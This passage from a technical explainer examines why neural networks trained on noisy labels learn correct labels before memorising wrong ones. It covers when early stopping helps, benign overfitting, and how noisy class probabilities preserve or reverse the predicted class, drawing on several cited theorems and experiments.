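The stopping time follows from the same calculation. In the reachable directions, the smallest squared singular value is proportional to nλ(C)/M, and the step size is proportional to M/(n‖C‖²). The number of steps is inversely proportional to the product of these two quantities. In that product n and M cancel, so the number of steps is proportional to ‖C‖²/λ(C).

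If the inputs in each cluster are identical, early stopping is unnecessary, because a network cannot give the same input two different outputs. When they differ slightly, J gains many small singular values, and the network can slowly fit the wrong labels along the corresponding directions. For this case, Li and colleagues compare the real training run with a hypothetical one on the cluster centres. The difference between the two runs' outputs grows with ε₀ and the number of steps, and stopping at T keeps it too small to change any predicted class.

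### How far do the weights have to move?

Li and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, about networks that do fit wrong labels. Take two inputs at most ε₀ apart whose training labels differ by at least δ. With high probability, a network that fits both has moved from its starting weights W₀ by at least the order of

‖W − W₀‖ ≈ δ/ε₀.

The result covers all weights within a distance of order √k of the start. It holds because a randomly initialised network gives two similar inputs nearly the same output. For each unit of distance the weights move, the difference between the two outputs can grow only by an amount proportional to ε₀. Even a single wrong label can require the network to fit different labels to two similar inputs, and the weights have to move twice as far to do so if the inputs are twice as close.

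More wrong labels push the weights further still. To fit them all, the weights must travel a distance of at least the order of

√(ρn/M) · δ/ε₀,

so four times as many errors per cluster double it. Learning the true classes takes a distance of only about √(M/λ(C)) in tightly clustered data, however many labels are wrong.

In the ten-picture example, the distance the weights must travel to fit each pattern is the length of the required change in the outputs divided by the pattern's singular value. Moving all ten outputs to 0.6 requires a distance of 1.90/3.15 = 0.6. Fitting the individual labels requires a further 2.53/0.1 = 25, about 42 times as far, and the gradients along the way are weaker.

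This explains why Hu and colleagues got similar test errors from early stopping and from a penalty on the distance from the starting weights. With a penalty of (μ/2)‖W − W₀‖², a network with a fixed Jacobian fits a fraction σ²/(σ² + μ) of the labels' component along a pattern with singular value σ. In the ten-picture example with μ = 0.1, the network fits 99% of the shared part and 9% of the rest. Its outputs are then 0.63 for correctly labelled pictures and 0.45 for mislabelled ones, almost the same as after 100 steps without the penalty.

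### Do real networks have fast and slow directions?

Li and colleagues checked the main assumption on real images by computing the Jacobian of a 20-layer network with about 270,000 weights on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles. Only 10 to 20 of the Jacobian's singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest. Learning speed along each direction depends on the square of its singular value, so the network learns along all the remaining directions at less than a hundredth of the top speed. The distribution of singular values looked much the same before and after training.

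A few strong directions help only if the correct labels lie along them. Oymak and colleagues measured this alignment with a similar network on 9,999 photographs of automobiles, airplanes and birds. The network had one output per class and therefore about 30,000 directions, and they counted the 50 with the largest singular values as strong. The table shows how much of the labels' squared length lay along those 50.

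| Training labels | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 52% | 97% |
| Half wrong | 34% | 56% |

A random list of numbers would have only about 0.2% of its squared length there. But this comparison makes the untrained network look slightly better than it is, because a third of the labels' squared length reflects only that the three classes are equally common, and a network can fit that part without looking at the images.

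The 56% in the last row shows that the fixed-Jacobian picture is incomplete. When half the labels are wrong, and the errors split evenly between the other two classes, the part of the labels predictable from the true class makes up 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 37.5% of their squared length. After training, the strong directions contained more than that, so they must have included part of the wrong labels. The singular values may change little during training, as Li and colleagues found, while the directions turn towards whatever labels the network is fitting.

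The timing still fits the theory. With half the labels wrong, test error was lowest at about epoch 100 out of 800 and then rose steadily. During that rise, the error on the test images stayed stable along the strong directions and grew along the weak ones.

Oymak and colleagues' theorems also apply to any starting weights, including pre-trained ones. If pre-training has aligned the strong directions with the new task's classes, a network should learn the correct labels faster without memorising errors any faster. That would explain part of the benefit of pre-training, but they did not test it on a pre-trained network. Their bound on test error is also too loose to be much use here. One of its terms is twice the share of the labels' length that lies along the weak directions. For the untrained network and correct labels, this term is 2 × 0.69 = 1.38, so the bound would allow an error above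 100%.

More recent evidence comes from networks trained with cross-entropy, where the effective rank of the last layer's gradients rises as the network memorises wrong labels. Bathula and Joshi proved that wrong labels raise this rank if they push even slightly in a direction that the correct labels do not use. The proof covers the gradients at a single moment in training, so it supports the claim that wrong labels push in scattered directions but does not explain why networks fit them after the correct ones.

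### How much noise does the theorem allow?

The experiments suggest that the limit ρ ≤ δ/8 is far stricter than necessary. Two classes with labels of −1 and +1 have a gap of δ = 2, so the theorem covers up to 25% wrong labels. With ten classes spaced equally between −1 and 1, the gap is 2/9 and the limit is about 2.8%. Yet Li and colleagues' early-stopped network tolerated about 45% wrong labels on the ten classes of MNIST.

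Most of this shortfall comes from how the theorem encodes classes, not from any property of networks. The table compares the theorem's limit with two ideal cases in which the network outputs exactly the mean label of each cluster.

| Classes | Gap δ | Theorem | Exact mean, one output | Exact mean, one output per class, symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 12.5% | 25% | 67% |
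| 10 | 0.22 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 99% |

The proof halves its limit by stopping once the remaining error is as large as the shift that the wrong labels cause. Putting all the classes on one scale lowers the limit further, and by more. If class 1 has the label −1 and class 10 has the label +1, a few examples of class 1 labelled as class 10 move the cluster's mean past class 2. With one output per class, as in ordinary classifiers, the mean is the share of each label in the cluster, and the correct class has the largest value as long as its label is the most common. Li and colleagues note that their limit shrinks as the number of classes grows, and leave a better one to future work.

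Early stopping also worked slightly beyond the limit in the paper's two-cluster simulation. The labels were 0 and 1, so the limit of δ/8 was 12.5%, but about 15% of the labels had been flipped.

The requirement that errors stay rare in every cluster matters more in practice. If blurred photographs of deer form their own cluster and annotators label 60% of them "horse", the shared direction pulls the whole cluster towards "horse". The network then learns the mistake as quickly as it would learn a correct label, so early stopping cannot help.

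### What the theorem leaves out

The network in the theorem has one trained layer, while the networks in the experiments have up to a hundred. The theorem also assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, the most common choice, because it has a kink at zero. Oymak and colleagues expect that such proofs can be extended to ReLU.

The theorem also uses the square loss instead of cross-entropy. In the ten-picture example, cross-entropy would lead to a similar compromise, giving all ten pictures a probability of 0.8 for "cat". But the speed of learning would depend on the current predictions, so the calculation with two fixed factors would no longer be exact. Li and colleagues used cross-entropy in their CIFAR-10 experiments and report that the square loss gave similar accuracy.

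The theorem's least realistic assumptions are probably those about the data. With ten clusters, ten classes and λ(C) = 1, every input must lie within c₂ × 0.002 of its cluster's centre, where all inputs have length 1. Photographs of the same class differ far more than that in their pixels. They may form tight clusters in a trained network's later layers, but the theorem requires the clusters to be in the input.

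Some tasks have no such clusters. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Similar inputs rarely have the same label in this task. For example, 5 + 7 and 5 + 8 share a number but have different answers. At the start of training, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones with every optimiser tested.

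Liu and Lu also found this reversed order early in training on MNIST, with a three-layer network that used all the examples at every step. This is harder to reconcile with the theorem, because digits of the same class do look alike and the theorem also assumes training on all the examples at once. They suggest that under such training, a wrong label can give its example a stronger push than a correct label gives. Their result concerns the first epochs, so it does not contradict the many experiments in which test accuracy peaks before the network has memorised the noise. But it does show that networks only tend to learn the correct labels first, and do not always do so.

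### When the network learns its own features

The last omission is feature learning. In Li and colleagues' proof, the network is so wide that its weights barely need to move, so the Jacobian stays almost constant. Researchers call this lazy training. The network then works like a linear model on features set by its random starting weights, whereas practical networks learn new features from the data.

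In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise the earlier theory on this ground and analyse a network that does learn a feature. Each input consists of a signal that depends on the true class, such as the shape of an airplane's wings, and random noise, such as the background. There are two classes, and each label flips with a probability below one half. The network is a small two-layer convolutional network with ReLU units, trained with binary cross-entropy.

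The analysis tracks two kinds of quantity. The strength γ measures how much the network has learned of the signal, and aᵢ measures how much it has memorised of the noise in training example i. Roughly, the network's score in favour of the given label is

γ + aᵢ if the label is correct, and aᵢ − γ if it is wrong.

In the first stage, every example affects γ. Correct labels raise it and wrong labels lower it, so it grows because most labels are correct. Only example i has much effect on aᵢ. By the end of this stage, γ is larger than every aᵢ, so aᵢ − γ is negative and the network assigns all the mislabelled examples to their true classes.

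The second stage begins once the correctly labelled examples have low losses and contribute little to the gradient. The mislabelled examples still have high losses, so they now dominate the gradient. Their aᵢ keep growing, and γ may even shrink for a while. By the time the training loss is close to zero, aᵢ has overtaken γ for a fixed share of the training examples, and the network predicts their wrong labels.

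Stopping at the end of the first stage gives a test error of at most exp(−d/(C′n)), where d is now the number of entries in each part of the input and C′ is a constant. This bound is tiny when d is much larger than n. At that point, every correctly labelled example has a loss of at most log 2, about 0.69, and every mislabelled one has a loss of at least log 2, so a threshold there would find all the wrong labels. But Li and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the two groups' losses overlapped once half the labels were corrupted.

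The theorem needs d to be larger than a constant times n². For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that would mean billions of entries per image, but the real images have 3,072. Han and colleagues' own simulation, with 100 examples and d = 2,000, did not meet this condition either, but both stages still appeared. Both stages also appeared when the researchers trained a deeper network, a VGG, on CIFAR-10 airplanes and automobiles with 20% of the labels flipped. The network's accuracy on the wrong labels first fell and later rose to 100%. A method that highlights the pixels behind each prediction marked wings and outlines at epochs 1 and 41, but scattered parts of the background at epochs 81 and 121.

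Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, reached a similar conclusion using methods from statistical physics. In their analysis, large two-layer networks learn features much faster than they overfit, and partly unlearn those features late in training. The networks favour simple solutions only if their starting weights already represent a simple enough function.

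Han and colleagues also prove that if training continues until the loss is close to zero, the test error is at least half the smaller of the two flip probabilities. With 20% flips in both classes, for example, the error is at least 10%. Without label noise, the same network can train to the end and keep a low test error.

This lower bound depends on how Han and colleagues built the test set. Each test input contains the noise part of a randomly chosen training example, plus some fresh noise. They intend this to represent misleading details, such as backgrounds, that occur in both training and test images. If a test input contains the background of a mislabelled example from its own class that the network has memorised, the network repeats the wrong label. The 10% arises because, with 20% of labels flipped and two equally common classes, a tenth of the training examples are mislabelled members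 of any given class.

Without such repeated details, memorising need not do this much harm. In the ten-picture example, an eleventh picture that resembles all ten equally would still get an output of about 0.6 at the end of training, because the changes that fit the two wrong labels cancel out for that picture.

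## Does fitting the wrong labels always harm accuracy?

In the ten-picture example, a network could fit two wrong labels and still classify a new picture correctly. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proposed in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (October 2026) that large, deep image classifiers behave in much the same way. If they are right, such networks can memorise every wrong label without losing accuracy, and early stopping does not help them.

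### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová built a training set of 7,000 CIFAR-10 photographs: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Nothing in a picture of an automobile predicts its label, so a network can fit these labels only by memorising them. During training, the researchers tracked the share of automobiles whose labels the network had not yet fitted, and the error on 2,000 new photographs of cats and dogs.

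In their simplest network, they fixed the filters at random values and trained only the output layer. The others were convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, and residual networks with nominal depths of 16 and 28. Each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained weights per training image. They trained the networks for 1,500 epochs with the square loss and a constant step size, without data augmentation or weight decay, and averaged the results over about 30 runs.

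As the earlier experiments would suggest, test error in the small and shallow networks fell at first, then rose as they fitted the automobiles. This rise was almost absent in the larger, deeper networks. They reached their best test accuracy only after memorising every automobile, and it hardly changed afterwards.

Memorising here means predicting the label the automobile was given, which is a weaker condition than interpolation. With the square loss, interpolation requires outputs of exactly −1 and +1, and the training loss was still above zero after 1,500 epochs.

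### Other training recipes

People rarely train image classifiers this way, so Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also tried a more common recipe with cross-entropy, random crops and flips, and a step size that shrank to 1% of its peak by epoch 400. They trained five architectures on 6,144 images, with over 400 weights per image, and followed most of them for 2,000 epochs. All five memorised every automobile, and their test error then stayed close to its lowest value.

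Changing the optimiser, step size or batch size did not alter the overall pattern either. The experiments on one residual network also varied the number of training images from 1,536 to 9,216 and the share of randomly labelled automobiles from 0 to 80%. Test error settled at very different levels, but it never rose much late in training.

A more demanding control used random labels on cats and dogs instead of automobiles, which look so different from both that a network might memorise their labels without disturbing the boundary between cats and dogs. A fifth of the labels were random, and about a tenth were wrong. With the square loss, the larger deep networks still reached their best accuracy after memorising all the random labels, although the error of some later rose visibly. With cross-entropy and augmentation, all five architectures stayed close to their best accuracy.

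The best epoch's error is the lowest of many noisy measurements, so it is partly luck. Some gap between the last epoch and the best one is therefore unavoidable, and a small gap does not show that late training did harm.

### A model in which training to the end is best

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed a kernel method to find out whether training to the end can ever be the best choice. A kernel is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. The method predicts a new input's label by adding up its similarities to the training inputs, each multiplied by a learned coefficient. The method resembles a network in lazy training because its features never change.

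The data follow the model in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026). Each input x is a random d-dimensional vector scaled to length √d. Most labels follow a rule, the sign of w·x for some hidden direction w, but a share ε is random. Half of the random labels match the rule by chance, so the flip probability is ω = ε/2.

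The kernel is a function h of the scaled dot product x·x′/d. This product is 1 for an input with itself and close to 0 for two different inputs, because long random lists are nearly perpendicular. Only the behaviour of h near 0 and at 1 therefore matters, and two numbers describe it:

μ₁² = h′(0),  μ⋆² = h(1) − h(0) − h′(0).

If the rows of X are the training inputs, the matrix of similarities between them is approximately

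μ₁² XXᵀ/d + μ⋆² I,

apart from a constant that does not affect the errors. The first term is the linear part of the kernel. It connects each example to the others, so it can learn the rule. The second term collects the higher-order parts and connects each example only to itself. It can absorb a random label without affecting new inputs, much like the extra number that Hu and colleagues gave each training example.

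At the end of training, the method fits every label exactly, but its predictions on new inputs match those of a linear model with a weight-decay penalty of strength μ⋆²/μ₁². The higher-order part therefore acts as a built-in regulariser. Stopping early adds more regularisation, which helps only if the built-in amount is too small.

How much the method needs depends on how predictable the labels are. The best linear function of the input accounts for a share a² = 2(1 − ε)²/π of the variation in the labels. The ideal penalty is the ratio of the unpredictable share to the predictable one, (1 − a²)/a². Early stopping therefore lowers the test error exactly when

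μ⋆²/μ₁² < π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová write the same condition in terms of a kernel angle γ, defined by tan γ = μ₁/μ⋆. Stopping helps when γ is larger than

γ_c = arctan[(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)^(−1/2)].

At or below this angle, test error keeps falling until the end of training. The threshold does not depend on the number of training examples or on the size of the starting coefficients.

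For γ = π/5, or 36 degrees, μ⋆²/μ₁² is 1.89, and the two sides of the condition are equal at ε ≈ 0.263. With this kernel, training to the end is best as long as no more than about 26% of the labels are random, which means about 13% are wrong. Beyond that, stopping early is better, but it lowered the test error by less than about half a percentage point across the noise levels and amounts of data plotted for this kernel.

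### How special is the best kernel?

The right-hand side of the condition is 0.57 with no random labels, 1.45 at ε = 0.2 and 8.8 at ε = 0.6, so noisier labels require a stronger higher-order part. Farné and colleagues give μ₁ and μ⋆ for several activation functions in very wide networks with a fixed random first layer. The ratio μ⋆²/μ₁² is 0.36 for ReLU, 0.09 for a smooth S-shaped function and 0.57 for a simple step. All three are too low to meet the condition once any labels are random, so these networks would benefit from early stopping. This agrees with the image experiment, in which the network with fixed random filters got worse late in training.

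A kernel whose higher-order part is too strong learns the rule poorly, even though its test error falls throughout training and it never needs early stopping. Only a kernel exactly at the critical angle reaches the lowest error that any kernel in the family can reach at any point in training.

Even this kernel is less accurate than the best possible method. With 10% random labels and about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, its test error is 20.8%, compared with an optimum of 20.1%. As the number of training examples n grows, the kernel's error falls in proportion to 1/√n, while the best possible error falls faster, in proportion to 1/n.

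The result also depends on the loss. Farné and colleagues repeated the analysis with the hinge loss, which is zero for an example once its output is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. With this loss, no kernel that fitted every random label had the lowest test error, although some came close.

Farné and colleagues found a similar result with real photographs, even with the square loss. They applied kernels to images of cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles, and varied how quickly similarity fell with distance. One kernel did best when fitting every label, but a different kernel with some regularisation did best overall.

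Networks that learn their own features may avoid this limitation. Farné and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on the same kind of data, then refitted only its last layer with penalties of different strengths. At the penalty with the lowest test error, the network still gave every automobile its random label. With untrained random features, the classifier with the best penalty failed to reproduce many of these labels. Training had apparently produced features in which the rule and the exceptions did not interfere, as at the critical angle. Neither paper explains how training does this.

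### Benign overfitting

A model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well, which theorists call benign overfitting. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in a linear model with more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights fit the data exactly in such a model, and they studied the one with the smallest norm.

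Suppose that the inputs vary strongly in k directions and only weakly in R others, all equally weak. Leaving out constants, fitting noise of variance σ² in n labels adds an error of about

σ²(k/n + n/R).

With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, the added error is about 2% of the noise variance, compared with 11% when there are 10,000 weak directions. The model fits the noise using weights on the weak directions, which barely affect predictions for new inputs. Spreading the noise over more of these directions reduces the harm. Their combined strength must also be small enough, or the model learns the true pattern poorly.

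Benign overfitting means that the final model comes close to the best possible one, but the model may still have been better earlier in training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove the stronger result that their critical kernel does better at the end of training than at any earlier time.

Overfitting is benign only under fairly narrow conditions. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) proves that overfitting is generally not benign in regression when the true relationship is not linear in the model's features. According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), theorists understand benign overfitting far less well outside linear regression, even for linear classifiers.

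### When test error falls twice

Test error can also fall, rise and then fall again during training, a pattern known as epoch-wise double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues observed it in image classifiers, but only when the labels were noisy. They conjectured that training longer has a similar effect to making the network larger, which can also make test error rise and then fall.

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, propose a different cause, which is that parts of a network learn at different speeds. Their simplest example is a linear model with two input features. For each feature, the error first falls as the model learns the true relationship and then rises as it fits noise. If one feature varies 0.15 times as much as the other, the model learns it about 44 times more slowly. The error from the fast feature may already be rising while the error from the slow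 one still has far to fall, so the total error falls, rises and falls again.

They found the same mechanism in a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. The last layer learned much faster than the convolutional layers. Using a smaller step size for the last layer removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. In an 18-layer residual network, slowing learning in the later half of the layers had a similar effect on the test error curve.

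When test error follows a double descent, an experiment that stops during the rise makes memorising wrong labels look more harmful than it would after the second fall. A second fall may also be what Toner and Storkey's stopping rule missed on CIFAR-10. But Heckel and Yilmaz still found it critical to stop where test error was lowest, so a second fall does not by itself make early stopping unnecessary.

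### Theories that predict late damage

Montanari and Urbani reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Boncoraglio and Zdeborová for two-layer networks that learn features. They consider networks with m hidden units, trained with the square loss to predict a continuous number. This number depends on one hidden direction in the input, plus random noise. If the output weights start small, training has three phases:

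1. **Feature learning.** The hidden units turn towards the relevant direction. Training and test error fall together, and how long this takes does not depend on m.
2. **A long plateau.** Training error falls slowly while test error stays roughly constant.
3. **Overfitting.** After a time proportional to m, the output weights grow large enough to fit the noise, and the hidden units turn away from the relevant direction. By the time the network fits all its training data, it predicts no better than a kernel method with fixed features.

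Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's networks had already memorised all the random labels when training stopped. In Montanari and Urbani's analysis, the damage comes while the network is fitting the noise, which suggests that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová did not stop before it began. Longer training might still raise the test error, because the fit was not yet exact and larger networks start to overfit later, provided the amount of training data grows in proportion to their size.

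The difference in tasks may matter more. Montanari and Urbani measure squared error on a continuous number, so any shift in the output affects the error, whereas a classifier's output can shift a lot without changing the predicted class.

Han and colleagues prove that fitting wrong labels late in training harms a classifier's accuracy, but their test inputs reuse background details from the training set. New photographs of cats and dogs probably repeat such details less closely.

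### Why do other experiments find late damage?

The conflict with other experiments is harder to explain, because those experiments also used deep networks and ordinary photographs. The table compares the two versions of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiment with two earlier ones. Its third column counts wrong labels only on images from the classes in the test set.

| Experiment | Classes tested | Wrong labels in those classes | Late in training |
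|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels on automobiles | 2 | None | Almost no damage in large, deep networks |
| Random labels on cats and dogs | 2 | About 10% | Little damage, but visible in some networks |
| Chen and colleagues, symmetric noise | 10 | 20% | Accuracy 7 points below the chosen epoch |
| Oymak and colleagues | 3 | 50% | Error rises steadily from about epoch 100 to 800 |

Neither the loss nor the step size seems to explain the difference. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found little damage with either the square loss or cross-entropy, and with either a constant or a shrinking step size. Hendrycks and colleagues also reduced the step size during their long run at 60% corruption, but accuracy still fell.

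Network size clearly matters in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiments, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues' network had 28 layers, as many as the deepest network in those experiments, and still lost 7 points of accuracy.

Some of the earlier runs lasted only 100 or 200 epochs, so they may have ended before a second fall in test error. This is less likely in the experiments by Oymak and colleagues, where test error was still rising after 800 epochs.

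A more promising explanation is which classes contain the noise. When only automobiles have random labels, every cat and dog in the training set still has a correct label, even if 80% of all the labels are random. A network that memorises a cat labelled "dog" has to make an exception among other cats, which is more likely to affect how it classifies new cats. The second version of the experiment put random labels on cats and dogs, and some networks then got visibly worse with the square loss, but it tested only one noise level, which was mild.

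Heavier label noise could explain the damage that Oymak and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues saw. The kernel model supports this, since more random labels can make early stopping useful for a kernel that did not need it before. But the amount of noise does not easily explain Chen and colleagues' mildest case, which has ten classes and 20% wrong labels. That is equivalent to redrawing about 22% of the labels at random, close to the 20% redrawn in the cats-and-dogs version.

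Chen and colleagues trained on ten classes and tens of thousands of images, whereas Boncoraglio and Zdeborová always used two classes and fewer than 10,000 images. A network that has learned a task very well may have more accuracy to lose by memorising wrong labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová did not test this, or heavier noise on the classes they evaluated.

Their experiments refute the general claim that memorising wrong labels must lower accuracy, but they do not justify training to the end on every noisy data set. Choosing among saved epochs allows for both cases, whether memorisation lowers accuracy or not, because the chosen epoch can be the last.

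All these comparisons of image classifiers measure only whether the predicted class is right. In the cross-entropy runs, the training loss kept falling long after the networks had fitted every random label, because their outputs kept moving closer to the training labels. Test error stayed flat during this time, so it did not reflect any change in the networks' confidence.

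## Why can the predicted class be right when the labels are noisy?

Regularisation limits memorisation, but label noise also makes the training target wrong, and regularisation does not correct that. Even with unlimited data, a network trained with cross-entropy learns the probabilities of the noisy labels instead of the clean ones. In Toner and Storkey's example of two clearly separated classes with 40% symmetric noise, a network that has memorised nothing gives each true class a probability of 0.6 instead of 1. It still predicts the right class every time, and Olmin and Lindsten proved that this holds much more generally.

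### From clean to noisy probabilities

Take one input x under simple non-uniform noise, with flip probability ω at that input. Its training label is class i if the clean label is i and did not flip, or if another class flipped to i. These two chances add up as they did for accuracy on noisy validation labels, with the clean probability gᵢ in place of A, which gives Olmin and Lindsten's lemma:

g̃ᵢ = (1 − ωK/(K − 1))·gᵢ + ω/(K − 1).

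Noise therefore multiplies every class's probability by the same factor and then adds the same amount. The factor is positive as long as ω is below (K − 1)/K, so the differences between classes shrink but their order stays the same. With ten classes and ω = 0.4, the factor is 0.556 and the added amount 0.044:

| Class | Clean probability | Noisy probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.900 | 0.544 |
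| Dog | 0.050 | 0.072 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.006 | 0.048 |

It follows directly that g and g̃ have the same decision boundaries if the prediction is the most probable class (Proposition 3.1 in the same paper). A network that matched g̃ exactly would be as accurate on clean test data as one that matched g, whether 10% or 80% of the labels were wrong. The noise rate can also differ between inputs, because the argument only involves comparing the classes of a single input.

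Whether the predicted class is right depends more on the noise than on the loss. Cross-entropy is one of many losses whose risk minimiser picks the most common label for each input. Olmin and Lindsten note that none of these losses would preserve accuracy if the noise changed which label is most common.

### What happens at the limit?

According to the lemma, accuracy with ten classes should stay high until 90% of the labels are wrong, where the factor reaches zero. Above that, the order of the classes should reverse. Zhu and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a small four-layer network, averaging over five runs.

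| Wrong labels | Factor in the lemma | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 99.0% |
| 40% | 0.56 | 98.3% |
| 80% | 0.11 | 91.3% |
| 85% | 0.06 | 84.9% |
| 90% | 0 | 9.1% |
| 95% | −0.06 | 0.1% |

At 95% noise, the true class is the rarest label for each digit, and the network almost never predicted it. The lemma assumes unlimited data, so it does not account for the drops in accuracy at 80% and 85% noise. At 80% noise, the true class has 20% of the labels and each wrong class has about 9%, so a network needs many similar examples to tell which is the most common. Training lasted only ten epochs, which probably left little time for memorising.

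### Does this explain early stopping and pre-training?

Olmin and Lindsten use Proposition 3.1 to explain the accuracy that Hendrycks and colleagues got from pre-training and that Li and colleagues got from early stopping. They picture the network first approaching the risk minimiser, which is g̃ when the labels are noisy, and then moving away from it as it overfits. A network that stops training near g̃ will choose nearly the same classes as one trained on clean labels.

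The noise in both experiments meets the proposition's condition. Hendrycks and colleagues redrew a share s of the labels uniformly at random, which turns the lemma into

g̃ = (1 − s)g + s/K.

The order of the classes is therefore unchanged at every corruption strength except s = 1, where the labels carry no information. Li and colleagues also corrupted their MNIST labels uniformly at random.

The proposition does not explain why training should pass near g̃ before overfitting. Olmin and Lindsten assume that it does, citing evidence that networks learn general patterns first, and do not establish how close it comes. Li and colleagues' theorem fills part of this gap for clustered data. In the ten-picture example, a single training step brought all the outputs close to 0.6, which is the noisy target: the mean of the noisy labels on a scale from −1 to +1 when 80% of them are "cat". The theorem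 also covers any pattern of label errors within a cluster, provided the errors are rare enough, whereas the proposition allows far more errors but requires them to be evenly spread.

Real networks also do worse than the proposition predicts. Chen and colleagues' early-stopped networks were 11 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise than with 20%, though the best class is the same at both noise levels. The factor in the lemma falls from 0.78 to 0.33 over this range, so the classes are harder to tell apart with the same number of images.

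### When errors favour one class

The proof needs errors to be spread evenly over the wrong classes. Suppose that a blurred picture shows a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4, and that annotators label 30% of such cats as dogs but make no other mistakes. The noisy probabilities are then

cat: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42,  dog: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58.

The best prediction is still "cat", but a network that learns the noisy labels perfectly will predict "dog". More data would only increase its confidence in the wrong class.

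The clearer a picture is, the higher the rate of labelling errors can be before the most common label changes. If the clean probability of "cat" is g and annotators label a share r of cats as dogs, "cat" remains the more common label only while g(1 − r) exceeds one half. For a picture that certainly shows a cat, r can be anything below 50%. The limit falls to 44% for g = 0.9 and 17% for g = 0.6. Ambiguous pictures therefore have the lowest limits, and people are also most likely to mislabel them.

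Zhu and colleagues prove that if every input's true class is certain, the best class is unchanged exactly when the true class remains the most common label for each input, however unevenly the errors are spread. They also prove that if the clean probabilities can take any values, only evenly spread errors always preserve the best class. This is because two classes can be almost tied, and any noise that favours the second, even slightly, can then put it ahead. So Olmin and Lindsten's condition can't be relaxed without assuming something about the clean probabilities.

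*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) measured accuracy when labels flip to only a few similar classes. If the true class is certain and errors are spread evenly over m wrong classes, the true class stops being the most common label at a noise rate of m/(m + 1). The table shows this limit and the accuracy of a 32-layer network trained with mixup on CIFAR-10.

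| Wrong classes a label can flip to | Limit | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 77.8% | 12.3% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 67% | 86.3% | 64.3% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 83% | 85.0% | 76.0% | 28.2% |

Accuracy collapsed each time the noise passed the limit, even with methods designed for noisy labels. When labels could flip to just one other class, the accuracy of CleanLab, which removes examples that are probably mislabelled, fell from 83.4% at 40% noise to 21.7% at 60%.

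Most labels in one region of the input space can also be wrong when the average noise rate is low. If 10% of all labels are wrong but the errors all fall on the same 15% of inputs, two thirds of the labels there are wrong. If those wrong labels all share one class, a network that learns the label probabilities perfectly and predicts the most likely class will misclassify all of these inputs. In simulations with clusters of points in a plane, Oyen and colleagues concentrated errors on points far from any class boundary, and accuracy fell clearly at noise rates of 10% and 20%. The effect was milder on CIFAR-10 when they made errors depend on the image. With mixup, 20% noise and one possible wrong class, accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 90.6% when errors depended only on the class.

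### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues propose a measure that covers all these cases. The relative signal strength at an input x compares how far the top class leads each other class under noisy and clean labels:

M(x) = minⱼ (maxᵢ g̃ᵢ − g̃ⱼ) / (maxᵢ gᵢ − gⱼ),

where 0/0 counts as infinity. Suppose that there are three classes, the true class is certain, and the noisy probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, with the true class at 0.6. Its lead over its closest rival has shrunk from 1 to 0.3, so M(x) = 0.3. In the example of the blurred cat, the noisy labels favour "dog". Taking j as "dog" makes the numerator zero and the denominator 0.2, so the signal strength is zero. With two classes, the measure reduces to

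M(x) = max{(g̃₁ − ½)/(g₁ − ½), 0}.

Under simple non-uniform noise, every lead shrinks by the same factor, so M(x) equals the factor in Olmin and Lindsten's lemma, 1 − ωK/(K − 1).

Signal strength concerns only the choice of class. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with clean probabilities of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. Noisy probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 are much closer to these than 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05 are, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between distributions. But their signal strength is slightly lower, 0.67 against 0.69, because the top class has lost a larger share of its lead over the next most likely class.

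Signal strength also limits what anyone can learn from noisy labels. Suppose that M(x) exceeds κ for all but a share ε of inputs. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any learning method, there is a problem of this kind on which its expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least about

((K − 1)/K)·ε + c/(κ√n),

where n is the number of training examples and c is a constant. The first term does not shrink with more data. Where the signal is missing, the noisy labels may be compatible with every true class, so the method can only guess, and a guess is wrong (K − 1)/K of the time.

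They then analyse the simplest method, which ignores the noise and picks the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy labels. Its excess error is at most about

ε + (c′/κ)·√(V/n),

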